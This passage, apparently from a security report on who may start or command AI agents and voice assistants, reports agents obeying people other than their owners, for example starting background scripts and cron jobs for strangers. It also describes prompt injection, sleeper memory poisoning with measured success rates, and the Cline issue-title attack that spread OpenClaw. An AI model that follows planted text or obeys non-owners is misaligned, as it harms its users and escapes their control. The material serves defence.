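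The proposed remedy is to recognise the owner by their permanent user ID. The program around the model is the best place for this check because it can compare the sender's ID with a stored one before the model processes the message, and withhold the more powerful tools if they don't match. If the ID is only included in the prompt, the model has to detect every mismatch and act on it.

However, a user ID identifies an account, not the person typing. An intruder who logs in with the owner's stolen password will have the matching ID. Each service also has its own accounts, so a Discord user ID can't verify who sent an email. An intruder can similarly get past a voice assistant by imitating the owner's voice.

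A more basic problem is that these agents often obeyed people who didn't claim to be the owner. The stranger who left two background scripts running on Ash's server got them started just by asking. An agent that works with other people can't ignore everyone except its owner, so its program needs separate limits on what each person may have it do. In other attempts, the agents refused to help with email spoofing and rejected a manipulation. But an agent that refuses one impostor may still accept the next, as the change of channel showed.

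### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An outsider can influence an agent without talking to it. In the search for trains to Leeds, the agent's program adds the text of each web page to the same prompt as the owner's request, and the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens. The program can label the web page as outside material, and developers train models to respect such labels. But whether the model does so depends on that training, because nothing enforces the boundary as a server enforces access by rejecting an invalid key.

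If a page that an AI agent reads contains a sentence telling AI agents to recommend a particular ticket seller, the agent might do so. This is called *prompt injection*. The outsider supplies only text, and the agent then acts with its owner's credentials and at its owner's expense.

An instruction planted on a web page has no effect until an agent visits the page, whereas an email can both start an agent and contain the instruction. In the email case, as with the courier check, the owner has authorised the start but not the task.

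The damage depends on what the agent can reach. Krebs on Security describes a rule of thumb from Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft, although an agent that cannot send data out could still delete files or waste money. Krebs also cites a warning from Orca Security that intruders already inside a company's network may find it simpler to manipulate an agent with trusted access than to break into the next machine.

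### Instructions that wait in memory

Planted text can also affect later sessions if it gets an assistant to save a false "fact" about its user. That memory can influence conversations weeks later, when the document containing the text is no longer in the conversation. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. In its milder example, a marketing page gets the assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. In a more serious one, the false memory would make the assistant send the user's exported files to an outside address.

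The attacker in their tests could not see or edit the assistant's memory and took no part in the later conversation. The attacker controlled only a document that the user gave the assistant to process. For the attack to work, the assistant had to save the false memory, the memory system had to retrieve it in a later session, and the model had to act on it. The overall chance of success is therefore

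P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

Pulipaka and colleagues first tested whether assistants would save the memories. They used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents ranged from news articles and legal filings to computer code. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change how the assistant talked or which preferences it attributed to the user, and in the other 200, how an agent used its tools. A save counted only if the stored memory had the same meaning as the intended one.

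They then tested 400 of the false memories, 200 of each kind, in new sessions without the original document. The conversational tests lasted three to six turns. The agent tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| False memory saved, GPT-5.5 | Up to 99.8% |
| False memory saved, GPT-5.4 | Over 97% |
| False memory saved, Kimi K2.6 | Up to 95% |
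| False memory saved, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent memories only | 15 successes, from a set of 200 pairs |
| All three steps succeeded, conversations | 41.0% to 73.9% |
| All three steps succeeded, agent tasks related to the planted goal | Up to 66% |

The paper also gives a range of 60% to 89% for agents, but the abstract defines this as how often a retrieved memory led to the action the attacker wanted, while the introduction defines it as how often the memory was retrieved. The overall rates in the table are easier to interpret, although they apply to a set-up in which separate software managed the memory.

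The differences between models matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a saved memory has an 80% chance of being retrieved and then a 75% chance of affecting what the agent does. A model that saves 99% of false memories would do what the attacker wants about 59% of the time. One that saves 7.5% of them, the rate implied by 15 out of 200, would do so less than 5% of the time. This is encouraging because it suggests that saving false memories is not inevitable. But Pulipaka and colleagues found that the defences which reduced saving were unreliable across models and against attackers who adapted to them.

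The later sessions covered subjects relevant to the planted memory, and the attacker could word the memory to resemble likely future requests. The results therefore estimate what happens when the subject comes up. Someone who never asks the assistant about drinks will not notice a false preference for one brand, and may never be harmed by it.

Like the note about the plumber, a poisoned memory has no effect until something else activates the agent. A heartbeat could do that with no user present. Checking the agent's replies may not help, because in some systems a separate program selects what to save after the agent has replied. The user would need to see what was saved and which document it came from.

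### The Cline attack

In early 2026, an attacker targeted Cline, an AI coding assistant, by combining planted text with a more traditional attack on software updates. The attack installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports, called issues, that people filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each new issue could start a Claude session, and anyone with a GitHub account could file one. The security firm grith.ai, quoted by Krebs on Security, says that on 28 January an attacker filed an issue whose title looked like a performance report but also contained an instruction to install a package. The workflow did not properly check titles for hostile content.

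To reach Cline's users, the attacker also had to exploit several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release process and send it out as an official update. Developers who installed the update also got OpenClaw, which had full access to their systems.

Two checks failed. At Cline, the workflow accepted a stranger's text as input to an agent, and Cline paid for that session. On the developers' machines, the update came through the official channel, so it passed as genuine. The developers had given Cline standing authorisation to act for them, and the attacker used it to install a program they had not chosen. Grith compares this to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

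OpenClaw still needs something to launch it and a model to call, so the number of copies that ever ran a model may be much smaller than the thousands installed. The installations were dangerous anyway, because the heartbeat meant that a copy with a model and a checklist could start itself on a machine whose owner didn't know OpenClaw was there.

A full repair has to cover both the publisher's release process and the machines that installed the bad update. The publisher has to keep text from strangers away from any agent that can influence a release, and fix the other weaknesses in the process. Withdrawing the update protects people who have not yet installed it. On machines that already have it, the owner must also remove OpenClaw, a separate program that a clean version of Cline would not necessarily delete. If OpenClaw ran, the owner should replace any credentials it could have read.

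### Which of these are new problems

One way to separate the old problems from the new is to ask whether the same attack would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model.

| Route | What gets the outsider in | What then runs | Who pays | Would it work without a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen credential | A valid key or login | A model at the provider | The account holder | Yes |
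| Open server | Nothing, as there is no check | A model on the owner's hardware | The server's owner | Yes |
| False owner | A copied display name | The owner's agent | The agent's owner | Only if the program trusted names |
| Planted instructions | Text that the agent reads | The agent, with its user's permissions | The agent's user | No, unless the program ran the text as code |
| The Cline attack | An issue title, then an official update | A Claude session, then possibly OpenClaw | Cline, then the developers | The update could; the title could not |

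LLMjacking is ordinary computer crime with a new product to steal. Thieves have stolen companies' cloud credentials for years, and the established defences apply: protecting the keys, limiting what each can do, capping spending and watching for unusual use. An open Ollama server needs the same treatment as an open database. These measures may be tedious to apply everywhere, but they are well known and can be tested.

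In the false owner case, the agent relied on the name, even though services such as Discord already provide a reliable number for each account. A conventional check of that number in the surrounding program can fix most of the problem. It can't settle what the agent should do when people are honest about who they are but ask for something the owner wouldn't want.

Unlike the other problems, planted instructions exploit a weakness in the model itself. Ordinary software has a similar weakness when a program mistakes data for code, but programmers can often prevent this by keeping the two separate. A model that summarises an email has to process its words, and a request in the email uses the same kind of words as a request from the owner. Training helps models tell these requests apart, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest, but 15 successful attacks are still too many if each one could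 send private files to a stranger.

Until there is a dependable way to separate instructions from the other text an agent reads, it is safer to assume that the agent will sometimes follow the wrong text, and its permissions should be small enough to make that tolerable. At Cline, the hostile issue title could affect users' machines only because of a series of other weaknesses. An agent that could read issues but had no access to the release process might still have followed the instruction, but no user would have received OpenClaw as a result.

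## Voice assistants that wake without being called

A voice assistant can start at the wrong moment with no intruder involved. By setting it up, the owner authorises it to start whenever someone says a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". If the software mistakes a line from a television show for the wake word, the assistant starts without anyone's permission. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (*When Speakers Are All Ears*, 2020) call this a misactivation, which they define as an unauthorised activation.

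### How a wake word works

A small program on the device, the detector, analyses sound continuously. Most smart speakers send audio to the company's servers only after the detector detects the wake word. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found a wake-word model smaller than 2 megabytes that used about half of the processor's time.

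The detector scores short, overlapping stretches of sound for their resemblance to the wake word. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) used 1.5-second stretches in its tests, with a new one starting every tenth of a second. At that rate, the detector produces 36,000 scores an hour, and a single false match can wake the assistant.

The Echo's scores ran from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.57 woke the device. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss, and the device did not light up or upload anything. The threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or on a call, presumably because its own sound made the wake word harder to detect.

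When the Echo's own check for the wake word gave a high enough score, the device turned on its light and began sending audio to Amazon, where a larger model checked again. If that model did not detect the wake word, the server stopped the upload, but by then the Echo had sent one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the larger model also detected the wake word by mistake, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

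Apple describes a similar sequence for Siri. A low-power detector runs continuously, and a more precise one checks its detections. Another system then checks whether the enrolled user spoke, and a last one estimates from the whole utterance whether the person was talking to Siri.

### The trade-off behind the threshold

A lower threshold catches more calls from people who mumble or stand far away, but the assistant also responds to more sounds that resemble the wake word. A higher threshold has the opposite effect, so the manufacturer has to balance missed calls against false activations.

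Apple's *Hey Siri* describes a partial solution to the trade-off between missed requests and false activations. If a sound scores just below the normal threshold, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the person repeats the phrase. This adds few false activations because it is so brief.

Suppose a voice assistant hears 10 hours of speech a day, including the television, and has 0.1 false activations an hour, or one a day. If the household also makes 10 genuine calls a day, one activation in 11 is false. A second check that rejects 90% of false activations and 2% of genuine calls would leave 0.1 false activations and 9.8 genuine ones a day. About one activation in 99 would then be false, but the household would lose one genuine call every five days.

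More generally, with *f* false activations and *g* genuine calls a day, and a second check that rejects a share *r* of the false ones and *m* of the genuine ones, the share of false activations is

*f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + *g*(1 − *m*)].

The share of activations that are false depends heavily on how often people use the assistant, even when the device is the same. In a household that calls it only once a day, half of all activations are false before the second check and about one in 11 are false afterwards.

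The rate of 0.1 false alarms an hour is also fairly demanding. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* set its threshold to miss as few calls as possible while allowing up to 0.5 false alarms an hour on its validation recordings. At that rate, this household would have up to five false alarms a day.

### What two teams measured in 2020

Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to record when each device lit up and checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had spoken the wake word.

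In the American tests, the Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, had the most distinct misactivations (54). A second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had 53 and Apple's HomePod had 51. These tests ran in two rounds, and a misactivation that occurred in both was counted once, so the Invoke averaged between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour. The paper's headline figure of 0.95 an hour is for the worst combination of device and show, the same Echo Dot with *Riverdale*.

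Most misactivations occurred in less than a quarter of the runs, even though every run used the same audio, so an owner who repeats a sentence to find out what woke the speaker will often fail. Most misactivations were short, but a tenth of those on the HomePod lasted 10 seconds or more, long enough to record something private.

Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof room, with a light sensor taped to each. They played 24-hour samples of television, news and speech recordings twice, and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. Two people confirmed that nobody had said the wake word or a related word. The table covers the English wake words and 288 hours of material, and excludes a set of dinner-party recordings with much less speech.

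| Wake word | Accidental triggers | Hours of material per trigger | Example of a sound that worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortana, Hey Cortana | 197 | 1.5 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 99 | 2.9 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 77 | 3.7 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 57 | 5.1 | A ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | 6.7 | "Eddard" |
| OK Google, Hey Google | 16 | 18 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 36 | "a city" |

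The HomePod did very well in the study by Schönherr and colleagues and badly in the one by Dubois and colleagues. One likely reason is that Schönherr's team discarded triggers that never recurred on replay, whereas Dubois's team counted anything that lit up the device even once. The two studies also used different audio. Neither is a sound basis for ranking brands, particularly now that the software tested is more than six years old.

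The second check varied just as much. Microsoft's servers rejected 96% of Cortana's 197 false triggers, all but 8. For the other wake words, the servers accepted roughly half of the false triggers. In the illustrative household, a check that rejects only half of the false activations leaves about one in 21 rather than one in 99.

Schönherr and colleagues then searched for accidental triggers systematically. They had a speech synthesiser read 50,000 English words in ten voices, which produced 826 triggers. They also built a measure of how far a word is from the wake word in sound:

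distance = (*s* × *S* + *d* × *D* + *i* × *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of speech sounds that have to be substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one into the other, and *N* is the total number of sounds. The weights *s*, *d* and *i* allow some changes to count more than others. The best fit had weights of 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24, so an extra sound mattered much less than a wrong or missing one. A refined version also weighted each individual sound. Of the 100 words it placed nearest to "Computer", 32 woke the speaker.

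A manufacturer could run such a search before choosing a wake word. Schönherr and colleagues recommend using two words, since adding "Hey" takes the user almost no effort. How much the wake word differs from everyday speech also matters. In the word search, the one-word "Echo" had fewer triggers than "Hey Cortana".

### Newer measurements

Recent research concentrates on checks made after the assistant has woken. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, tested one such check at Samsung Research America on 3,667 interactions with a commercial assistant. People had labelled 2,358 intended and 1,309 unintended. This is a test set, so the proportions don't measure how often the assistant wakes by mistake in ordinary use.

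One study compared two versions of a check for unintended activations. In the first, a language model estimated how likely it was that each activation was unintended, and the check blocked the request if that estimate reached a threshold, so a higher threshold lets more requests through. The second version also learned from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a request.

| Confidence needed to block | False activations stopped, plain check | Genuine requests blocked, plain check | False activations stopped, with learning | Genuine requests blocked, with learning |
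| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 55% | 6% | 43% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 3% | 41% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

The genuine requests in the table are 100 recordings with clean audio. With background noise, unclear pronunciation or similar problems, the plain check at 0.85 blocked 21% of genuine requests, and the version with learning blocked 7%. These figures may overstate the benefit of learning, because the evaluation included some of the interactions that version had learned from. On 180 separate errors by the plain check, the version with learning corrected 54%.

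Neither version comes close to the 90% and 2% in the illustration. With learning, a threshold of 0.85 and imperfect audio, the household would be left with about one false activation in 17.

Televisions still trigger voice assistants by mistake. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) tests a detector that judges whether speech is addressed to the device or to another person. Its false-trigger rate was 2.1% at baseline and 7.8% with a television on. Using sound alone, the detector missed 17% of the speech meant for the device. Adding video reduced this to 7%, but many people would accept having to repeat themselves to avoid having a camera in the living room.

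### Deliberate imitation

Anyone who can make a sound near a smart speaker can try to start it. In 2015, researchers found that Google's assistant accepted "cocaine noodles" as "OK Google". By 2020, several teams had shown that they could give voice assistants commands that people nearby could not hear or understand, so someone in the room might not notice an attack.

Schönherr and colleagues point out that smart speakers used voice profiles, which recognise the owner's voice, mainly to personalise answers. The profiles did not affect whether the speaker woke, since guests were supposed to be able to use it. A similar voice or a recording could also match the owner's profile.

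Speaker recognition also relies on a score and a threshold. A strict threshold may reject an owner who has a cold, while a loose one may accept a relative who sounds similar. A cloned voice is harder to reject than a stranger's because software generates it to resemble a particular person, so a low error rate among ordinary speakers doesn't show that the system can reject a clone. Like the copied display name that fooled an OpenClaw agent, a matching voice is weak evidence of who is asking, too weak for unlocking a door though good enough for choosing a playlist.

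### The Apple and Google settlements

False activations have led to two large settlements in the United States, both in lawsuits filed in 2019. The companies did not admit wrongdoing, and neither case produced a trial verdict on how often the assistants woke by mistake.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a privacy case over Siri. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that Siri recorded conversations when no one had said "Hey, Siri" or pressed a button, and that Apple passed recordings to contractors for review or shared data with advertisers. The order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers American owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private communications were obtained by Apple or received by third parties because of an unintended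 activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024.

Claimants could receive up to $20 a device for at most five devices. *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You*, from the claims website Open Class Actions, reports that the average was about $8.02 a device. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to explain how users can opt in to sharing recordings.

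On 13 October 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement of a privacy lawsuit over Google Assistant. The plaintiffs alleged that the assistant recorded people after "false accepts", Google's term for sounds mistaken for the wake phrase, and after alarm events such as breaking glass. They also alleged that contractors received some of the recordings. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users objected to receiving advertisements after such recordings.

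About 1.49 million people filed claims in the Google Assistant settlement, according to National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!*. People who bought a Google device can expect $18 to $56 each, while people whose conversations were recorded can expect $2 to $10. The recorded group gets less because the court had earlier refused to let it sue as a class, which made its claims much weaker. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) notes that no money goes out until the court enters a final judgment.

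### Safeguards and what they cost the user

A button is the most dependable safeguard. If the assistant analyses speech only after someone presses the button, neither a television nor a cloned voice can start it. But the user loses hands-free control, which is much of the appeal for someone who is cooking or driving.

A microphone switch lets the owner use the speaker hands-free at other times, but they have to remember to turn the microphone off before a private conversation and on again afterwards. Schönherr and colleagues cite interviews in which most people preferred to unplug the speaker, partly because they didn't trust the switch.

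An indicator light doesn't inconvenience the user, but it comes on only after an activation has begun, and someone has to be looking to notice it. The light was a reliable signal on nearly all the speakers Schönherr and colleagues examined, but Xiaomi's appeared to upload audio from near misses without turning it on.

Owners can make some devices less sensitive to the wake word, but they then have to repeat themselves more often. Moving the second wake-word check from the company's servers to the device would prevent the short audio upload that happens before a false activation is rejected, but it requires a more powerful device.

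The assistant can ask for confirmation before risky actions. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes, asked participants what they would do if the speaker overheard them discussing a family gathering and ordered food for it. Asking for confirmation could stop that order, but not the recording. The extra step makes sense for purchases, messages and door locks but would be irritating for weather queries. A spoken "yes" is weak protection because it could come from the same television or imitator that woke the assistant. Confirming on the owner's phone is slower but much harder to trigger by sound.

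## Access rights: who may start a system

A smart speaker responds to anyone within earshot. Most other AI systems require an account, and the account's rights determine whether its user can start the system.

### How a server decides a start request

Consider a bookkeeping firm with four people and an agent that matches payments to invoices and emails customers who are late. Tom, the bookkeeper, logs in to the firm's control page and clicks "Start". The server then does four things:

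1. It authenticates the request by checking that the token from Tom's browser is genuine and has not expired. The token shows which account is asking.
2. It looks up what that account may do. The firm may have given rights to a role (bookkeepers may start the agent), set conditions (only in office hours) or tied rights to a relationship (only the person in charge of a client's file).
3. It compares the request with those rights and decides. If no rule permits the start, it refuses.
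4. It records the account, the request, the time and the decision. Refusals belong in the log too, since a string of them at 3 a.m. may be the first sign of an intruder.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the policy decision point, where software decides whether to allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, where it blocks the request or lets it through. A correct decision has no effect on a request that can reach the model without passing the enforcement point. If the firm's control page checks every login but the serving program behind it also accepts requests from the internet, an outsider can bypass the page.

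The same steps apply when an agent asks to launch another agent. That request comes from a model's output, which Surapani and colleagues treat only as an input to the decision.

Permission to start a run does not determine what the run may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report, passes it to another agent for review and sends it out. Reading the records, sending them to an outside service for processing, sharing the draft with the reviewer and delivering the report each need their own permission. At the bookkeeping firm, Tom may start the agent, but the run needs separate permission to email a customer.

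### Four rights that often come together

Access to an AI system commonly includes four rights. The right to *use* it covers sending requests while it is running. The right to *start* it covers loading a stored model or launching an agent, including after someone has stopped it. The right to *change its schedule* covers heartbeats, cron jobs and other triggers. The right to *grant access* covers giving any of these rights to someone else.

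The four access rights differ mainly in how long their effects last. A question to a running model is over when the reply arrives, whereas a new schedule continues to authorise runs until someone changes it back. Granted rights can remain in force after the account of the person who granted them is closed. Anyone who can grant rights can usually also give themselves any of the other three.

Suppose everyone at the firm shares one account, called "office", with all four rights.

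| Person | What the job requires | What can go wrong with the shared account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya, director | Granting rights | She wants to know who changed the schedule, but every log entry has the name "office" |
| Tom, bookkeeper | Using and starting the agent | He changes the nightly run to every ten minutes for a test and forgets, which turns one activation a day into 144 |
| Priya, part-time technician | Starting the agent and changing its schedule | She leaves the firm and still knows the password |
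| Jack, trainee | Using the agent | He lends the password to a friend, who can now start the agent, reschedule it and let in others |

With separate accounts, Tom could not have changed the schedule, and Jack's friend could have done no more than use the agent. Maya could close Priya's account without giving everyone else a new password. But in such a small firm, nobody else can give Priya's replacement access if Maya is ill, so the firm needs to keep a spare credential for granting rights somewhere safe.

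The separation also has to hold when someone makes the request through an agent. In the two-week OpenClaw trial, a researcher who owned neither of two agents got a permanent cron job created just by starting a conversation between them. The agent that created the job had the right to create timers, but nothing checked whether the person talking to it did. A server that receives a request for a new timer should check the rights of both the agent and the person behind the request.

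### Giving an agent only what it needs

Under the security principle of *least privilege*, each account has only the permissions its work requires. This is easier to apply to a person than to an agent, because nobody knows beforehand exactly which tools an agent will choose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posed this problem to the public as an open question in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

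One approach is to match an agent's permissions to its plan. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, a research system that selects the permissions needed for the plan an agent proposes, and Progent, which checks each tool call and requires approval before an agent's permissions can expand. Plans for the same job can need different permissions. For example, an agent that processes invoices on the firm's own computer doesn't need the right to send them to an outside service.

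Surapani and colleagues also discuss just-in-time permission, where the agent starts with very few permissions and receives another when an action requires it. The agent needs a credential to make that request, so one credential identifies the agent and a separate one permits the action. When the timer starts the invoice agent at night, the agent has a credential that proves only which program it is. The server checks the owner, the rules and the requested action, then issues a second, short-lived credential for that action. If a thief copied only the first credential, the server could still refuse to issue the second.

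### An identity for the agent

NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that it has quickly become common for people to let an agent use their login, which makes it impossible to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. The agent can also do everything the person can.

Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes a rule in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent that does a job for the whole business, such as sorting support tickets, acts under its own identity with permissions for that job. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but every request carries the person's identity as well. The agent may then do only what both are allowed to do. If *U* is the set of things the user may do and *A* the set the agent may do, the run is limited to

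*U* ∩ *A*,

the things that are in both sets. If Jack may read invoices but not email customers, an agent that may do both can only read invoices when it works for him.

*AI Identity* (2026) describes how a token can identify both the user and the agent. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token with the user in one field and the agent in another. A service that receives this token can check the whole chain of delegation. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) extends the principle to sub-agents. Each should have its own identity, distinct even from that of the agent that launched it, so that the firm can cancel one sub-agent without stopping the others.

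Separate identities are harder to achieve outside companies. A shop cannot easily tell a customer from the customer's agent if the agent logs in with the customer's password, and the shop has no control over how people set up their agents at home.

### Passing on part of a permission

An agent that launches a sub-agent has to give it some permissions, and it should never give more than it has. If *P*₀ is the set of permissions a person holds, *P*₁ the set they pass to an agent and *P*₂ the set the agent passes to a sub-agent, the rule is

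*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The same goes for any further steps. The symbol allows two neighbouring sets to be equal, but *AI Identity* states the principle more strictly, so that every step must narrow the permissions.

| | Read invoices | Email customers | Launch sub-agents | Pay suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
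| Sub-agent | Yes | No | No | No |

If the sub-agent tries to email a customer, the server refuses, even though the invoice agent and Tom may both do so. The sub-agent cannot get the right to pay suppliers from the invoice agent, because the invoice agent does not have it. The sub-agent also cannot launch anything, so the chain ends with it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes an optional depth limit that also ends the chain, without relying on each agent to withhold the right to launch. Expiry times should follow the rule too, so that a sub-agent does not hold a permission for longer than the agent that gave it.

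OAuth, the most common standard for giving software limited access to an account, has a token exchange feature that can list everyone who passed a permission along. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that this feature does not itself narrow the permission at each step.

Tokens called macaroons can do this with some fairly simple cryptography. The issuer has a secret key *K* and computes a signature

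*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier),

where *H* is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. To add a restriction such as "invoices only", the holder computes

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, restriction)

and passes on the restriction and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove one, because that would take the earlier signature. The issuer, who knows *K*, repeats the whole calculation to check the token.

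The cryptography guarantees that permissions never grow along the chain, but it doesn't ensure that the initial permissions are suitable. Zhou and Zhang note that some systems use a model to choose permissions for the task, and a model can choose too many. It can also be unclear whether one permission is narrower than another. "Read invoices" is clearly part of "read and edit invoices", but "correct obvious errors" may or may not be part of "tidy the ledger".

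Sub-agents with narrow permissions can also do together what neither could do alone. For example, if one may read bank statements and another may email customers, they can leak a statement when the first passes its results to the second. The subset rule permits this as long as the parent agent holds both rights. *Bounded Agents* proposes tracking what has already happened in a session and rejecting forbidden combinations. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems, so a firm that needs this protection now is probably better off keeping the two rights in separate agents that cannot exchange data.

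### Published standards and drafts

Much of the technology for agent identity already exists, while the parts specific to agents are mostly in draft.

| Standard or proposal | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives software limited access on a user's behalf | Published and widely used |
| SPIFFE | Gives running programs identities that other programs can verify | Available and in use |
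| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key, so a copied token is not enough | Published |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Adds details of a specific transaction to an OAuth request | Published |
| Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol | Controls access to tools | In use, but follows the draft OAuth 2.1 |
| WIMSE and Transaction Tokens | Carry identity and limits through a chain of programs | In development |
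| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Treats agents as programs with delegated authority | Draft |
| FIDO authenticators for agents | Would tie a consumer's agent to its user | Early work |

NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026 proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply such standards to agents, and drew more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for every agent to have its own identity, a person or organisation accountable for it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten.

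The demonstration project was still being planned, according to the description of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and the practice guide with example set-ups has not yet been published. None of this is binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that such frameworks frequently influence regulators and buyers. The industry has also produced its own guidance, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (version 1.0, March 2026).

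South and colleagues (cited by Surapani and colleagues) argue that permissions in ordinary language need translating into access rules that people can review. SAGA, a research system, separates the right to contact an agent from permission for each later request. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and challenge it afterwards.

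A company can therefore give its agents separate identities and short-lived tokens now, but it can't yet expect a standard product to enforce the limits of a task. For example, an ordinary OAuth permission may allow an agent to send email without restricting the recipients or the purpose.

### How long access lasts after revocation

The identity company Okta sells a service for managing agents that includes what it calls a kill switch. According to Okta's support page, an administrator has to operate it manually by disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server that issues the agent's tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator revokes them. Disabling only the record leaves credentials and linked applications unaffected, according to Okta's help page on agent status.

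Okta's product announcement goes further than the support page, claiming that a feature called Universal Logout can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. The support page is more specific about what administrators must do, so an owner should base plans on it unless a test shows that the tokens stop working. The same limitation appears in GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, where existing tokens remain valid until they expire, even after an owner permanently revokes the agent.

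An agent's access token can still work after an administrator disables the agent, because many services check tokens without contacting the server that issued them. They verify the token's signature and expiry time, which don't change when the agent is disabled. A service that checks the token with the issuer on every request can reject a revoked token immediately, but each request then takes longer and fails if the issuer is unavailable.

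Suppose a token is valid for *L* minutes and the agent gets a new one only when the old one expires. If the administrator cuts off new tokens when the current one is *a* minutes old, access lasts another *L* − *a* minutes. If issue times are evenly spread, every age from 0 to *L* is equally likely and the average is

(1/*L*) ∫₀ᴸ (*L* − *a*) d*a* = *L*/2.

With a 60-minute token, access continues for up to 60 more minutes, and for 30 on average. There is a one-in-four chance that access continues for more than 45 minutes.

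A real agent's tokens can stay valid for longer than this average. If the program renews its token at the halfway point, the token always has at least 30 minutes left, and 45 on average. An agent with several sub-agents may have several tokens. If *n* tokens have independent, evenly spread issue times, the last one expires after *nL*/(*n* + 1) minutes on average, which is 50 minutes for five tokens.

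Five-minute tokens would reduce the wait to at most five minutes, but the agent would have to renew its token 12 times an hour and would stop soon after the token server failed. That may be acceptable for an agent that can move money. But if nobody notices a problem for two hours, cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five saves only about 27 minutes on average. In that case, it would probably help more to follow Okta's advice for customers who need a fast response, which is to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for the people on duty.

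Many agents also have a refresh token, which lets them obtain new access tokens without logging in again. SecureAuth's *The new JML gap* puts the usual lifetime of refresh tokens at 90 days or longer, and some last until someone revokes them. SecureAuth sells identity software and has an interest in the problem, but anyone can check a service's token settings. If access tokens last an hour, an agent can renew them about 2,160 times with a 90-day refresh token. The half-hour average therefore applies only if the administrator has blocked the refresh token too.

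A sub-agent may also continue after its parent has changed plans. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, which maps who authorised whom. When someone withdraws an authorisation, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. If Tom and Maya have both authorised the same sub-agent, cancelling Tom's permission does not stop it from working for Maya. This protects her work, but it would surprise an administrator who thought they had shut the sub-agent down. An agent that runs on its own hardware can keep computing without any token, so revoking its access is not enough to stop it in an emergency.

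### Agents that nobody remembers

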